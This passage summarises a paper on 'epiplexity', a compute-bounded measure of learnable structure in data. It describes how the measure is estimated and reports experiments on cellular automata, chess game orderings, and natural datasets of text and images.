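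The definition limits how long P\* runs, but not the time needed to find it. The parity of 10 particular bits out of 100 has a short, fast program, so the definition counts it as usable structure. Gradient descent may fail to find it, but a learner that solves linear equations would need only slightly more than 100 noise-free examples. Which structure can be found in practice therefore depends on the learner as well as the amount of computation allowed.

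Nobody can search all programs for P\*, so the paper estimates epiplexity by training neural networks. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and using it to encode M tokens takes another 2NM. For each computing budget, the paper looks for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description. It measures the network's part of that description either by regret or by the requential code.

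Regret is easier to calculate, but the argument for using it shows only that a program of roughly that length exists, and that program might take far too long to run. The requential code has a known running time, but calculating its length takes 2 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The two methods mostly ranked datasets in the same order.

The clearest experiments use cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step. A rule determines each cell's next colour from only its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. The researchers ran three of these rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

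| Rule | Estimated epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | low | low |
| 30 | low | high |
| 54 | high | medium |

The models learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving on rule 54, because it produces moving patterns whose collisions are partly predictable. So three programs of practically equal length generated data with very different amounts of learnable structure.

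Another experiment on rule 54 compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that could work through the intermediate rows. At low compute budgets the direct model did better, and its estimated epiplexity rose as it learned more about the patterns. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly became better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. That model had probably learned the 8-bit rule and was applying it repeatedly. An observer with too little time to do this needs a longer description of the same data.

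The researchers also trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the final position first made the data harder to predict and raised its epiplexity. After further training, both groups of models did equally well at chess puzzles, but those trained with the final position first were better at judging which side was ahead. The researchers stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns and doesn't guarantee that the structure helps with any particular task. Rule 15 has low epiplexity, and models predict it almost perfectly.

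Among natural datasets, web text had the highest estimated epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small pictures. Over 99% of the information in the pictures was unpredictable to the models, mostly exact pixel values. The paper suggests that this helps explain why training on text transfers to more tasks than training on images. It also reports that an existing method of choosing training text raised epiplexity and improved scores on other tasks. The improved scores are more informative than the rise in epiplexity, because the method favours text on which the loss is falling quickly, which almost directly increases the regret used to estimate epiplexity.
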